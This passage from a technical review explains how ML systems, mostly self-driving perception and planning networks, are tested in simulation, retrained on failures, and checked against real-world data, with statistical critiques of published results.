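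Some of these differences are small. If an image's precision typically differs from the average by 30 percentage points, each figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The effects of closeness (6.5 points) and of the model among close cars (5.5 points) are then both below two standard errors, yet only closeness became the diagnosis. The features also interact. Varying the model and colour gave 80.3% against the original background but only 61.3% when the background varied too.

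Retraining tested the diagnosis more directly. Fremont and colleagues replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images and measured the results on 400 ordinary test images:

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Crops, flips and blurs of the failing image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

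The close cars raised precision by 4.5 points and lowered recall by 1.1 points. If equal numbers of test images contained one, two, three and four cars, there were about 1,000 cars in all. In that case, false reports fell from roughly 190 to 130, while missed cars rose from 73 to 84. The rise in missed cars could be due to chance, but the change might still make a driving system less safe, because missing a car at short range is usually more dangerous than a false report.

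Ordinary image augmentation lowered precision, probably because the network overfitted to 400 variants of a single picture. This is good evidence against retraining on one example, but not against augmenting a whole training set. The narrower class, close cars at a shallow angle, helped less than the broader one.

### Training for a rare condition

An engineer who already suspects a weakness can write its scenario program directly. Fremont and colleagues expected trouble when one car partly hides another. They trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 images from an existing set, "Driving in the Matrix", whose makers had let the game's own drivers wander and taken screenshots at intervals. They then replaced 250 of these images, or 5%, with pictures of overlapping cars from a six-line Scenic program. They repeated the training eight times with different random selections of images:

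| Measure | Trained on original images only | Trained with 5% overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, original test set | 72.9 ± 3.7% | 73.1 ± 2.3% |
| Recall, original test set | 37.1 ± 2.1% | 37.0 ± 1.6% |
| Precision, overlapping cars | 62.8 ± 6.1% | 68.9 ± 3.2% |
| Recall, overlapping cars | 65.7 ± 4.0% | 67.3 ± 2.4% |

If the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, the 6.1-point gain in precision on overlapping cars is about 2.5 times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large about three times in 100. A tester who trained only one network on each set would have ranked the two sets wrongly about one time in five, so the repetition was necessary. The close-car results don't include the spread between training runs, so some of that 4.5-point gain may be luck.

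Average performance on the original test set hardly changed, although the spread is wide enough that a loss of about 3 points could have gone undetected. The same program generated the training and test images of overlapping cars, and it always put the second car 4 to 10 metres behind the first and 1.25 to 2.75 metres to one side. The network may therefore have learned these arrangements better than it learned overlap in general. Testing it on images from a second program or a different simulator could show whether it did.

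### A taxiing aircraft from failure to repair

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* applies the same steps to a whole closed-loop system. In TaxiNet, a neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading error. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing gave the network to researchers at Berkeley without describing its training images, so the researchers couldn't predict its weaknesses from gaps in the data.

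Their Scenic program varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

The researchers plotted the robustness of each run against each feature. The aircraft performed poorly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It veered off between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, because another runway crosses there and the markings disappear. On clear afternoons, when the runway was bright, its performance still fluctuated for no obvious reason.

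Pictures from those afternoons suggested that the aircraft's own shadow caused the fluctuations. The shadow enters the image shortly after noon and then moves across it, and clouds make it much fainter. To test this, the researchers fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran the test once normally and once with the simulator's shadows switched off. Without shadows, the fluctuations disappeared. This is much better evidence than the plots, because only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs.

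To find which component was at fault, they made another substitution, replacing the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading. Every failing case they retested then met the specification. The controller therefore works when its inputs are right, although a more tolerant controller might have met the specification despite some of the network's errors.

For retraining, they generated new sets of the same size as the original:

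| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same program, spread evenly by a Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement in the success rate came from more varied training data rather than from giving extra weight to failures. The random set alone removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The difference between 0.6% and 0.5% in the last column is about four runs, which is too few to be meaningful.

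The last set drew half of its starting positions from the 400 metres around the crossing, up from a fifth. It also drew more from the first 400 metres of the runway. With the network trained on this set, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the crossing, although it typically still strayed several metres from the line. Over the rest of the runway, this network did worse than those trained on the other two new sets.

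The overall success rate therefore depends on where aircraft start. Suppose, with invented figures, that the extra images raise the success rate from 65% to 80% in the two emphasised stretches and lower it from 95% to 90% elsewhere. In the test, 40% of starting positions are in the emphasised stretches, so the overall rate rises from 83% to 86%. At an airport where only 10% of runs start in them, the same change would lower the overall rate from 92% to 89%.

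The researchers acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and TaxiNet was only a prototype. They completed one round of testing and retraining and suggest more.

### Adding the failures to the training set

The TaxiNet researchers also tried the more obvious remedy of keeping the old training set and adding failures to it. They took the network trained on random draws, enlarged its training set by 20%, and trained it further. The share of successful runs rose from 82% to 85% when the added images were random, stayed at 82% when they came from a failure distribution learned by the cross-entropy method, and fell to 73% when they were all of the crossing.

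Without the random images as a control, the researchers might have credited the failure images for an improvement that any extra images would have produced, had the failure images raised the score to 84%.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, had reported much better results for added failures. Their generator pasted one to three cars onto photographs of roads and varied the cars' positions and the picture's brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness. SqueezeDet, trained on 1,500 such pictures, had a precision and recall of about 98% on 750 others. They then searched for counterexamples, pictures on which its precision or recall fell below 75%. They added 750 of these to the training set and kept others for testing. The table gives results on a mixed test set of counterexamples:

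| Images added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Crops, flips and blurs of the training images | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples, random search | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples, Halton sequence | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy method | 78.4% | 78.7% |

Retraining on counterexamples helped more than ordinary augmentation, and varied counterexamples helped most. Those from the cross-entropy method improved recall by only 2.4 points, perhaps because they were too similar to one another. More varied counterexamples took longer to find, averaging 92 seconds each with the Halton sequence compared with 30 seconds with random search.

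The test set exaggerates these gains because it consists of pictures on which the old network failed. Suppose the old and new networks each fail on 1% of pictures, independently of each other. On the old network's failures, the old network scores 0% and the new one scores 99%, although they are equally reliable. Ordinary augmentation benefits from the same effect, so comparing the retrained networks with each other is more informative than comparing them with the old network in the first row. The comparison lacks the control that did best with TaxiNet, which here would have been 750 new random pictures from the same generator.

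The search still found new failures after each round of retraining. After one round, the chosen network had a precision of 82.0% on held-out counterexamples from that round but only 59.2% on the next batch, which the search had found by attacking the new network. After two rounds, the figures were 82.2% and 53.1%. Performance on the original test set rose slightly, so adding the failures to the training data did no visible harm there.

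The time needed to find new failures is a better sign of progress. The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50. They sampled uniformly, so the time per counterexample is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the failure rate. If each search sought the same number of counterexamples and generated pictures at the same speed, p fell by a factor of about four between the first search and the third, and by at least eight by the fourth. These rates are for pictures from the generator, which has only 35 backgrounds and 36 cars.

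### Rules extracted from failures

Dreossi and colleagues recorded the features of each counterexample in an error table and looked for common combinations. In one table of 500 counterexamples, a white car facing away on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera, appeared 13 times. In a later experiment, they concentrated the search on the car models and backgrounds most common among the failures. This search found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for uniform sampling. Adding 250 of the pictures that caused these failures to the training set gave about the same accuracy as adding 750 from random search.

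Counting features only among failures can mislead, because a feature that is common among failures may be just as common among successes. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, compared the two groups. They generated 950 images from each of four Scenic programs, labelled SqueezeDet's result on each image as correct or incorrect, and used two methods to extract rules. A decision tree repeatedly splits the images by a feature, such as distance or time of day, to separate correct results from incorrect ones. The anchors method starts from a single image and looks for a short condition under which the result nearly always stays the same.

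They then added each rule to its Scenic program as a requirement and generated 500 new images. Testing a rule on new images shows whether it fit the original ones only by luck.

| Scenario | Failure rate, original program | Failure rate, best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car crossing a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging in low sun | 38.3% | 83.4% |
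| Sudden lane change ahead | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The first rule requires the other car to be a particular model and within 8.84 metres. SqueezeDet again did worse on close cars, even though Kim and colleagues had trained it on different images. The rule also limits the car's map coordinate. Because the camera never moved, this limit is another way of describing the car's distance from it, and it would be meaningless on another road.

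The figures are somewhat biased in the method's favour, because Kim and colleagues chose the best of four variants after seeing the results on the new images. In the lane-change scenario, one variant produced a failure rate of 9.9%, slightly below the original.

A rule can have a high failure rate and still describe few of the failures. The winning rule in the lane-change scenario specifies the models of three cars and adds three conditions on colour. If each car is equally likely to be any of the 14 models, fewer than one scene in 2,700 has those three models, so the rule covers at most about one failure in 500 and would make a poor basis for a new training set.

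### Tracing an error to training labels

Scenic can help an engineer find conditions missing from the training data, but a failure can also come from incorrect data. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) uses a probabilistic program to find the labels responsible for a classifier's error. In its example, a script has labelled every car in the training set as an animal, so the classifier labels a new car as an animal too. Correcting one label doesn't change this prediction, because the remaining wrong labels outnumber it.

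Their program scores each training label as follows:

1. Draw an alternative set of labels, most of them the same as the recorded ones.
2. Keep the draw only if the label in question differs from its recorded value and a classifier trained on these labels does not make the error.
3. Restore the recorded value of that one label, retrain, and check whether the error returns.

A label's probability of sufficiency is the share of kept draws in which the error returns. Suppose three cars have wrong labels, and two wrong labels are enough to cause the error. Each label keeps its recorded value with probability 0.9. After the program corrects the first label, the error remains only if both other labels are still wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A draw therefore passes step 2 with probability 0.19. Exactly one of the other labels is still wrong with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18,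 and in those draws restoring the first label's wrong value brings the error back. The first label's probability of sufficiency is 0.18/0.19, or about 95%. For a label that doesn't affect the classification, it is zero.

Retraining a classifier for every draw would take too long, so Chakarov and colleagues used an approximate formula instead and reused the same draws for all the labels. They tested the tool, Psi, by corrupting 10% of the labels in known datasets. In one test, they labeled every film review containing a certain word as negative. All the labels that Psi flagged were wrong with boosted decision trees, and 58% were wrong with logistic regression, compared with 10% of labels picked at random. Flipping the flagged labels without checking them reduced the decision trees' error on new reviews from 26% to 21%. The error had been 18% before the corruption.

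Psi did poorly on one of the two datasets with random label errors, where only 11% to 18% of the labels it blamed were wrong. These errors had barely changed the classifier, so there was little effect to trace back to them. Chakarov and colleagues implemented the method only for logistic regression and boosted decision trees, whose training can be approximated with a simple formula. Such a method also could not have found the shortage of close cars in SqueezeDet's training set, because it can blame only labels that exist.

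### Learning from rare events without exaggerating them

Adding rare conditions to a training set makes them seem more common than they are. Importance weights can correct this for a system that learns by trial and error.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, considered a simulator in which the tester can change the probability of a rare event. If the true probability is ε and the simulator uses ε̂, each step when the event occurs has weight ε/ε̂, and every other step has weight (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). Their algorithm also learns ε̂, moving it toward the event's share of the total value, with gains and losses both counted as positive.

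In one test, they estimated the long-run value of a plan for a data network linking ten cities, where broken links were rare but very costly. The probability that a link was down on a given day was 0.00896, and the algorithm raised it to 0.155. A day with a failure therefore had a weight of 0.058, and a normal day had a weight of 1.17. The weighted estimate settled quickly, while the estimate from the usual method fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value. The method requires the tester to know the true probability, and it evaluates a fixed plan without improving it.

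*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) extended the idea to learning the policy itself. Its algorithm alternates between improving the policy, using weights that correct for the altered simulator, and changing the simulator's probabilities to make the policy updates less noisy. Ciosek and Whiteson tested it on an underpowered car that has to climb out of a valley. In 1% of runs, the landscape shifted and every penalty was 1,000 times as large, so these runs could account for about 91% of the expected penalty (0.01 × 1,000 = 10, against 0.99 for the rest).

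When the policy could distinguish normal runs from rare-event runs, Ciosek and Whiteson's algorithm raised the rare event's probability from 1% to about 80%. Ordinary training barely reduced the average penalty, because nearly all its experience came from normal runs. Their algorithm learned the normal runs more slowly, but this mattered little here. Without the weights, it would have produced a policy suited to a landscape that usually shifts.

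### Retraining driving programs on generated crashes

*ScenePilot* (2026) notes that very long training on adversarial scenarios can also teach a car to avoid collisions by simply stopping. To avoid choosing such a policy, it saves versions during training and picks the one with the fewest collisions among those that complete more than 30% of the route on average. The dangerous event typically comes after the first 30%, so the rule excludes cars that never reach it, but a car that becomes much too timid after the event could still qualify.

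Impossible scenarios cause similar trouble, because training on a crash that no driver could have avoided teaches nothing useful. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) checks for this by letting a rule-based driver with privileged information attempt each scenario. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, instead compute an escape path. They discard a scene if no path clears the other vehicle by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay, which removed 15% of their scenes. They then retrain the car to imitate the escape path, which serves as the training label.

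Seyam and colleagues diagnosed the failures of two driving networks, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, before retraining them. In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's simulated crashes, the network had detected the other vehicle, so they concluded that planning was at fault and retrained only that part. But they counted a vehicle as detected even if the network missed it up to half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so some of the supposed planning failures may have begun with a late detection.

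Rendering video throughout the search for dangerous manoeuvres would have taken thousands of hours of computing, so the researchers used a small adapter to give each network's planning component the true positions of the surrounding vehicles instead. They rendered only the 50 scenes they kept for each network, and mixed these with ordinary recordings to retrain it without making it worse at normal driving. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%.

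These tests partly address the concern that the networks overfit to a simulator. The training scenes came from a generative video model, while the closed-loop tests used reconstructions of recorded streets, so the networks couldn't have improved just by learning the video model's quirks. However, both kinds of scene were derived from the same collection of recorded drives, though from different parts of it.

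Each network improved most when trained on scenes designed to make it fail. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 points when Seyam and colleagues trained it on its own such scenes, but by only 6.7 points when they used SparseDrive's. Failures are thus partly specific to the network, and an old collection of crashes may be much less useful for a new design. *RefineDrive* (2026) follows the same reasoning and builds its training set from the current policy's own at-fault collisions and departures from the road.

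Percentages from different papers are hard to compare. *CriticalScenes* (2026) also retrained SparseDrive and, on the same collision benchmark, reports a fall in the collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%. That final rate is almost exactly Seyam and colleagues' starting rate. The set-ups must have differed in some way that affected the collision rate more than either retraining method did.

The labels used in retraining can matter more than the scenarios. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that retraining a planner on their generated scenarios lowered its failure rate in dangerous situations. The size of the improvement depended on the following distance, in seconds, that the labels required, not on the generator. An engineer might therefore credit the generated scenarios for an improvement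 that came from teaching the car to keep its distance.

Several groups also check whether retraining worsens driving in ordinary traffic. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) tests its retrained policies separately on risky scenarios and on 200 ordinary recorded ones kept out of training, and reports no loss on the ordinary ones. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares its training method with an earlier adversarial one, CAT, in normal traffic. Its policy completed 77% of the route on average, compared with 67% for CAT's. The collision rates were 16% and 18%, a difference well within the spread. Both policies were trained adversarially, so this comparison can't show whether either drives worse than one trained only on ordinary traffic.

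### Measuring the repaired system

Retraining changes which situations cause failures but not the operating distribution, so a proposal learned on the old system may sample the wrong places. In the gust example, the system failed when X exceeded 4, with a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, and the tester centred the proposal at 4. If retraining moved that limit to 5 but made the system fail below −4.2, where it used to be safe, a proposal still centred at 4 could miss the new failures.

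The true failure probability after the repair is 1.36 in 100,000, so the system is only 2.3 times safer. If the tester makes 450 draws from the old proposal, however, about 70 will fail, and the estimate will be close to 2.9 in 10 million, with an apparent relative error of 16%. The system will then seem 110 times safer. The estimate is too low because the old proposal almost never produces the failures on the other side, as in the two-sided wind example.

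The tester can still include the old proposal in a new mixture, along with runs from the operating distribution and a fresh search on the repaired system. The importance weights remain correct for the repaired system. The old failures are also worth rerunning to check the repair, but the tester can't use them for the new estimate because the engineers trained the system to pass them.

Choosing among several repairs introduces another error. Suppose engineers retrain ten networks that happen to be equally safe, estimate each failure probability with a relative error of 10%, and keep the network with the lowest estimate. If the errors are independent, that estimate will be about 15% too low on average, because picking the lowest estimate favors networks whose failure probability was underestimated. The engineers need new runs of the chosen network to get an unbiased estimate.

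## Whether the modelled conditions match the world

Fresh runs of the repaired system give an unbiased estimate of how often it fails in the simulator. Its failure rate on the road may still differ. The operating distribution may give some conditions the wrong probabilities, the simulator may get the physics or the sensor images wrong, and the road may have conditions that the scenario program cannot produce.

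Extra runs reduce none of these errors. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, divide the difference between a simulated failure rate and a measured road rate into chance error in the simulation, chance error in the road sample, and the gap between the true simulated rate and the true road rate. More data reduces the two chance errors, but narrowing the gap requires a better model.

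### Small errors in the tail

In the wind example, gusts have a standard deviation of 1 and the run fails when a gust exceeds 4. If the true standard deviation is 1.1, failures are more than four times as common. The same 10% error matters more as the limit moves further out:

| Limit | Failures per 10 million runs, standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 228,000 | 345,000 | 1.5 |
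| 3 | 13,500 | 32,000 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 317 | 1,380 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 27 | 9.6 |

At a limit of 4, a 1% error in the standard deviation changes the failure probability by about 17%. Estimating that probability to within 10% therefore takes about 14,000 independent measurements of real gusts, although 450 well-chosen simulations give the same precision once the distribution is known. The 14,000 measurements are enough only if gusts really follow a bell curve, and they can hardly test that assumption above 4, because on average fewer than one of them would fall there.

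Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied rare events that occur when many random inputs add up to a large total. They found that missing data on extreme inputs harms estimates far more when the inputs have heavy tails. Suppose a run fails when ten random delays have too large a total. If each delay follows a bell curve, an extreme total usually comes from ten moderately long delays. For a total with a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, the delays average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and 1,000 recorded delays include plenty that long.

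Now suppose that each delay exceeds x seconds with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. The total exceeds 65 seconds with probability about 7 in 100,000, nearly always because of a single delay of around 50 seconds. The longest of 1,000 recorded delays is typically about 11 seconds, so a tester who draws delays from the recordings will almost never see a failure.

Resampling the recordings to estimate the uncertainty (the bootstrap) doesn't reveal the problem, because no resample contains a delay longer than the longest one recorded. Huang and colleagues found that the bootstrap vastly understated the uncertainty for heavy tails, even when the number of records approached 1/p. Fitting a special curve to the extreme values helped somewhat but could introduce bias.

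A tester can at least report how much the estimated failure probability depends on the assumptions. *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities* (2021) treats quantities such as the standard deviation as uncertain and measures how the failure probability responds. In the wind example, standard deviations from 0.9 to 1.1 give failure probabilities from 0.44 to 13.8 in 100,000. Frequencies can be just as uncertain. If a fleet has met two closed lanes in 20,000 trips, the 95% interval for their frequency runs from 0.12 to 3.6 per 10,000 trips, a thirtyfold range. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) represents such frequencies as intervals when it compares a set of test scenarios with real operation.

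Another option is to compute the worst case. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) estimates the highest failure probability under any distribution within a chosen distance of the assumed one. This equals the probability, under the assumed distribution, of a somewhat enlarged failure region. The result can be very pessimistic. If distance means how far probability has to move on average, a distance of 0.08 is just enough to include the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1. But the worst distribution within that distance makes the run fail 4.3% of the time, about 300 times as often as that bell curve does.

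### Reweighting old runs

A tester who obtains a better operating distribution doesn't always have to repeat the simulations. Each run's result stays the same, and only the importance weights change, to P_new(x)/q(x). In the wind example, the 450 draws from the proposal centred at 4 also give an estimate for a standard deviation of 1.1, with a relative error of about 9%.

Reweighting old runs fails if the old proposal never produced situations that now matter. The three-line fog program never places cars less than 25 metres apart in fog. If recordings show that drivers come closer than that, the tester has no such runs to reweight.

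Reweighting also works badly when the new distribution is much wider than the proposal. If the true standard deviation were more than about 1.41 times the proposal's, the variance of the estimate would be infinite.

Small corrections to many irrelevant quantities also make the weights very uneven, just as small shifts in a proposal do. If each run includes another 500 such quantities, and their standard deviations also change from 1 to 1.1, reducing the error to 10% takes about 37 million draws. The tester could leave the irrelevant quantities out of the weights, but with a black box it is hard to tell which ones those are. In the traffic simulations of *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), a fixed proposal that was too far from the target vastly underestimated the failure probabilities, because very few runs dominated the estimates.

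### Failures that exist in only one world

Reweighting can't correct a run in which the simulator produced the wrong outcome. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured how often this happens with a small-scale car on indoor tracks. It compared the real car with a simulated copy and with a mixed set-up in which the real car drove while software added virtual objects to its sensor data.

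One of the two driving programs was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other was modular, with a depth sensor to detect obstacles and a separate planner. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Driving program and test | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
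| Camera network, same obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator thus missed real failures in two tests, and in another it showed failures that did not occur in reality. In an easier test, with obstacles on straight stretches, neither program failed in any set-up.

To find the cause of the modular program's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true obstacle positions. The program then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, and the typical distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The simulated depth sensor had evidently been too accurate. With eight runs in each group, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as four failures to none about 8% of the time, but the closer match between the paths also supports this explanation.

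The simulated car's physics was also wrong. Its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns and 14% too small on right turns, probably because its makers had calibrated it on right turns.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) points out that visual realism does not prove that a perception system relies on the same evidence in real and synthetic scenes. For example, a detector might recognise simulated cars by edges that are sharper than any real camera would record. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) evaluates simulated weather by whether it reduces recognition performance in the same way as real weather, which is a more useful standard than visual realism.

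### From the simulator to the track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) took cases from simulation to a test track with a full-size self-driving car. They simulated 1,294 cases involving a pedestrian, and 2% were unsafe. They selected seven cases and ran them on the track 23 times in total.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
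|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| Safe or marginal | 15 | 1 (6.7%) | 14 (93.3%) |

The simulation was useful for choosing what to test. Cases that were unsafe in simulation were about nine times as likely as the others to be unsafe on the track, and the team could find them without doing 1,294 track runs.

The same results are much weaker evidence about the failure rate. If the percentages in the table applied to all 1,294 cases, the car would be unsafe in about 7.8% of track runs, almost four times the simulated rate. About 84% of those unsafe runs would come from cases the simulator had not marked as unsafe, because there are far more of those cases.

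That projection depends on one unsafe run out of 15, a rate with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 32%. The projection is probably too high, because the 15 runs included marginal cases. The 23 runs also repeated only seven cases, so they contain less information than 23 independent cases would. A better estimate would need many more track runs of randomly chosen cases that passed in simulation.

### Comparing failure rates

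Zhao and colleagues propose a formal check of whether events occur at the same rate in a simulator as on the road. In their illustration, a tester observes 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but these data give only 83% confidence. After the simulator is improved, 2,000 new runs produce 58 near misses (2.9%), and the confidence just passes 95%. A further 50,000 runs give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

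That narrow interval describes the simulator. Based on the road sample alone, the near-miss rate is between about 1.8% and 5.0%, and the check accepted a gap of up to 2 percentage points, so the 50,000 runs add little to what the tester knows about the road. A team that keeps adjusting the simulator until it passes may also be fitting it to chance features of those 500 scenarios.

This check provides almost no evidence about rare failures. If the probability of failure on the road is 1 in 100,000, there is a 99.5% chance that 500 road scenarios contain no failure, and in that case a simulator in which the car never fails would pass. Testers with enough road data to check the failure rate directly could measure it without a simulator. They therefore have to check more common events and separate parts of the model, then argue that the agreement extends to rare failures. *From Nominal Intensity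 to Equivalent Rainfall* describes one standard that requires simulated traffic to match recorded traffic in its near misses, speeds, following distances and yielding, as well as in the frequency, type and severity of crashes.

*Sim2Val* (2025) uses simulation in a way that doesn't require the simulator to be right. The tester runs the same situations on the road and in the simulator, and then computes

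road estimate = R − β(S − M),

where R is the average road result, S is the average simulated result for the same situations, M is the average over a much larger set of simulated situations, and β is a chosen constant. If the road sample happened to contain unusually hard situations, S will exceed M and the formula lowers the estimate. A constant bias in the simulator affects S and M equally and cancels out.

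With enough simulated runs and the best β, the variance falls to 1 − r² of its original value, where r is the correlation between road and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of road runs needed to about a fifth. For rare failures that are equally common on the road and in simulation, r is roughly the share of road failures that also occur in simulation. If that share were 62.5%, the tester would still need 61% of the original road runs.

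Regulators and rating bodies also ask for physical comparisons. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and summarises the main official guidance. UNECE, the United Nations commission that oversees international vehicle regulations, recommends in its guidelines that testers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any claim that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. But its procedure allows the simulation to assume ideal perception, which would have hidden all four real failures of the modular small-scale car.

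Among operators, Waymo has published a method for testing collision avoidance that links its scenarios and pass criteria to a stated objective.

Only 61 of the 235 studies used measures from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Three studies covered all four.

### Searching recordings for a simulated failure

Track tests are slow and expensive, but companies already have large collections of labelled recordings. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to search these recordings for a scenario written in Scenic. If a detector fails in a simulated scenario, an engineer can find real recordings of the same scenario and check whether the detector fails on them too.

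The search uses the labels, which give each object's position, lane and behaviour at each moment:

1. It translates each object's behaviour in the program into a state machine, a diagram of the actions that the object can take and the conditions for switching between them.
2. It assigns objects in the recording to objects in the program.
3. It checks whether the program could have produced the first moment of a stretch of the recording.
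4. It follows the recording step by step, keeping only the states that agree with the labelled behaviour. If every object still has a possible state at the end of the stretch, the recording matches.
5. If there is no match, it tries other stretches and other assignments.

For example, one program makes a car change lanes when it comes within a random distance, from 1 to 15 metres, of a stationary car. At 10 metres, the car could stay in its lane or change lanes, so the search accepts either. The search therefore tests only whether the program could have produced a recording, not how likely it was to do so.

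Kim and colleagues tested four scenarios on five 20-second clips each. Their method was right for 16 of the 20 clips, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, two general-purpose models that received the video and a description in English. The models also had to identify the right objects. With only 20 clips, the lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance, and newer models would probably do better. The difference in speed is much clearer. The search took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for GPT-4o and 6 seconds for Claude 3.5.

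The search is provably correct when the labels are accurate, and its four errors came from wrong labels. In one clip, a car that turned left was labelled as switching from a left turn to a right turn. Search time grows exponentially with the number of objects. Eight objects allow up to 40,320 assignments, and the search hit its 10-second limit. The search supports only part of Scenic, without ordinary variables, so it couldn't handle the earlier program that draws a parked car's distance once and stores it.

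The experiments tested the search but did not check whether any simulated failure recurred in the matching clips. This check would work better for a detector than for a complete car, because a recording doesn't change when the car brakes. Finding no matches is weak evidence that a scenario is unrealistic. If 400 clips were a random sample of driving and none matched, the scenario could still occur in up to 0.75% of clips, by the 3/N rule.

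### Conditions outside the program

O'Kelly and colleagues accept that a failure probability is meaningful only to the extent that testers can estimate the operating distribution. They based their own distribution on traffic videos, which they note don't show how people behave around self-driving cars. But they argue that their search can still find dangerous scenarios efficiently when the distribution is inaccurate.

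The wind example supports them. The system fails above 4 whether the standard deviation is 1 or 1.1, so a proposal learned with the wrong value still finds real failures. But the order of repairs may be wrong. A second fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000 looks three times as common as the wind failure if the standard deviation is 1, but is less common if it is 1.1.

Critics are more concerned about conditions that the program leaves out. A review by Lambertenghi and colleagues argues that repeated success in tests does not show how a system will behave in omitted conditions, and that tests that share modelling errors are not independent evidence. This objection also applies to the search, which can find failures in conditions that the program makes too rare but not in those it never generates.

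Let u be the share of real trips that meet conditions outside the program, and let p_u be the failure probability on those trips. If p is the failure probability on all other trips, the overall probability is

(1 − u)p + u·p_u.

Suppose p is 1 in a million, one trip in 10,000 meets an omitted condition, and the car fails on a tenth of those trips. The true failure probability is then 11 in a million, however precisely the tester has estimated p.

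If the tester knows nothing about p_u, the omitted conditions could add as much as u. Showing that u is below 1 in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million randomly chosen trips, none of which meets a condition outside the program. The tested car doesn't have to make these trips, so recordings from ordinary cars could help. A search like Kim and colleagues' could flag recordings that match no program, but it would miss anything the labels don't describe. If the labels have no category for traffic cones, a lane closed by cones may look like an empty lane.

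u also changes over time. Zhao and colleagues cite new roads and roadworks as reasons operating distributions shift, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that older traffic data may be less relevant to a new system. If a city introduces a new layout for closed lanes, u can rise overnight without changing any earlier test result.

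## Rare outputs of language models

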